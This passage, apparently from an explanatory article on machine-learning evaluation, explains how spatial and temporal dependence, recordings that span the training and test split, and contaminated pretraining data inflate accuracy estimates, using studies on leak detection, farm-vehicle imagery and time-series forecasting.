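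Linnenbrink and colleagues reran the Amazon simulation with four sampling designs, from randomly spread locations to a sample that lay entirely outside the mapped area. The matched method gave reliable estimates for the first three. In the fourth, every form of cross-validation, including the blocked one, was too optimistic because the mapped area contained conditions that the sample did not. Distance is only a proxy for how hard a prediction is, and no way of splitting the data can test a model on conditions missing from them. Linnenbrink and colleagues suggest reporting accuracy only for the part of a map where the inputs resemble the training data.

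### Shuffled series and gaps in time

For time series, the equivalent of a random split is shuffling the examples before dividing them. This is sometimes valid. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo proved in 2018 that ordinary cross-validation is valid for autoregressions with uncorrelated errors.

The temperature example shows why. Hold out the pair $(z_t,z_{t+1})$ and fit the coefficient $\hat a$ to all the other pairs, including later ones. The squared error on the held-out pair is

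$$\varepsilon_{t+1}^2-2\varepsilon_{t+1}(\hat a-\rho)z_t+(\hat a-\rho)^2z_t^2.$$

Only the middle term could bias the estimate. In a long series, $\hat a-\rho$ is close to the average of the products $z_s\varepsilon_{s+1}$ over the other pairs. If $s$ is earlier than $t$, $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is independent of all the other factors in the middle term. If $s$ is later, $\varepsilon_{s+1}$ is independent of the others. Each product in the middle term therefore has mean zero, so cross-validation estimates the true error almost without bias, even though it uses later observations to predict earlier ones.

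This argument fails when the errors persist. Suppose a network forecasts the temperature 24 hours ahead from a window of 32 values. The best possible forecast has an error of almost exactly 1, because $0.8^{24}$ is less than 0.005. After shuffling, the training set usually contains the windows that end one hour before and one hour after the test window. Each shares 31 of its 32 values with the test window, and their targets are the temperatures an hour before and an hour after the test target. A network that matched the test window to these two and interpolated between their targets could reach an error of 0.22 without any ability to forecast.

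Testing on a later period prevents this. The right gap between training and test data depends, as with maps, on how people will use the model. A model retrained every night to forecast the next day needs no gap, but one trained once and used for a year needs a long gap, as the exact formulas for ridge regression showed.

### Which examples to keep together

Testing on later data does not help if the training and test data are similar for reasons other than closeness in time. In *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection*, Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues (2026) re-examined a classifier with a reported accuracy of 100%. The classifier used pressure readings from a six-metre test pipe carrying air and water to tell whether the pipe had no leak, one leak or two.

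The data cover 15 combinations of air and water speed. Each combination has one 30-second recording per leak state, which Suleiman and colleagues cut into 52 overlapping five-second windows. The original study had trained on the first 80% of the data and tested on the rest, so for every test window, the training set included earlier windows from the same recording with the same label. A classifier could therefore succeed by recognising the recording instead of the leak.

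With this kind of split, Suleiman and colleagues measured 93.3% accuracy. When they held out each combination of speeds in turn and removed the speeds from the classifier's inputs, accuracy fell to 59.1%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The change of split accounted for 30.7 percentage points of the drop, and the missing inputs for the other 3.5. The classifier also raised a false alarm for 34.1% of the windows without a leak. Eight other classifiers, including a neural network, scored between 39.4% and 61.6%.

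The blocked test may be somewhat too harsh for a plant that always runs at known speeds. Two of the combinations on which the classifier did no better than guessing had the highest water speed in the experiment, so extrapolation probably contributed to those failures. But the classifier clearly can't be expected to reach 93.3% accuracy at a new speed.

Keeping whole recordings together may still not be enough. Kang (2026), in *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability*, examined a collection of farm-vehicle video. Its official split never divides a recording, but different recordings often show the same fields. Under that split, a network using a near-infrared camera had an overlap score (the area that prediction and truth share, divided by the area that either covers) of 0.339 on the edges of rice paddies, compared with 0.009 for one using a colour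 camera. When no site appeared in both the training and test sets, the near-infrared network scored 0.015 and the colour network 0.059.

Those pairs of scores come from different frames, so Kang also compared two near-infrared networks on the same frames from one site. The network trained on other frames from that site scored 0.172, and the other scored 0.016. The advantage that a second camera shows on the official split disappears in a new field, so that split is a poor guide to whether to buy one.

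### Dependent test data

Dependence within the test set makes a score less certain, even when the training and test data are split correctly. Kang calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole recordings. For one comparison between cameras, the interval included zero with this method but excluded it when single frames were resampled. Having only three sites limited the conclusions even more. Adding near-infrared to colour raised the score for tilled paddies by 0.032 and 0.010 at two sites and lowered it by 0.075 at the third, so the average across sites cannot show whether the second camera helps.

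Faghih and colleagues used a test that treats pixels as independent to compare their models. It gave a $p$-value of about $10^{-140}$ for the difference between the two best models, whose F1 scores differed by 0.0007 on average. The researchers note that statistical significance means little with so many pixels. Predictions for neighbouring pixels also tend to be right or wrong together, so the effective number of test pixels is much smaller than the 39,191 used in the calculation.

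### Benchmarks and pretraining data

Benchmarks can leak even without a random split if the training data contain copies of the test data. Faghih and colleagues cite a study which found that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100, two standard collections of photographs, had duplicates in the training data. Searching for duplicates can solve this problem for photographs, but not for time series.

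The difficulty matters most for time-series foundation models, large networks pretrained on many series and applied to new ones without further training. Suppose the test series is the temperature at one station, and the pretraining data contain the same months at a neighbouring station. The two series are not duplicates, but if their hourly noise terms have a correlation of 0.9, the neighbour's record explains 81% of the noise variance at the test station. If the lowest possible error for next-hour forecasts is 0.36 without that record, a model that had memorised it could in principle reduce the error to 0.07. Series from different fields can also share information, for example when a recession affects sales, traffic and electricity use in the same months.

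Removing the test series from the pretraining data does not prevent this leak. Testing only on periods after the last date in the pretraining data is safer, because it also excludes related series from those periods. But it does not make the test series independent of each other. If the errors on 1,000 series from the same months have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, their average is only about as precise as the average of ten independent errors. A benchmark therefore also needs test periods that are far apart in time.
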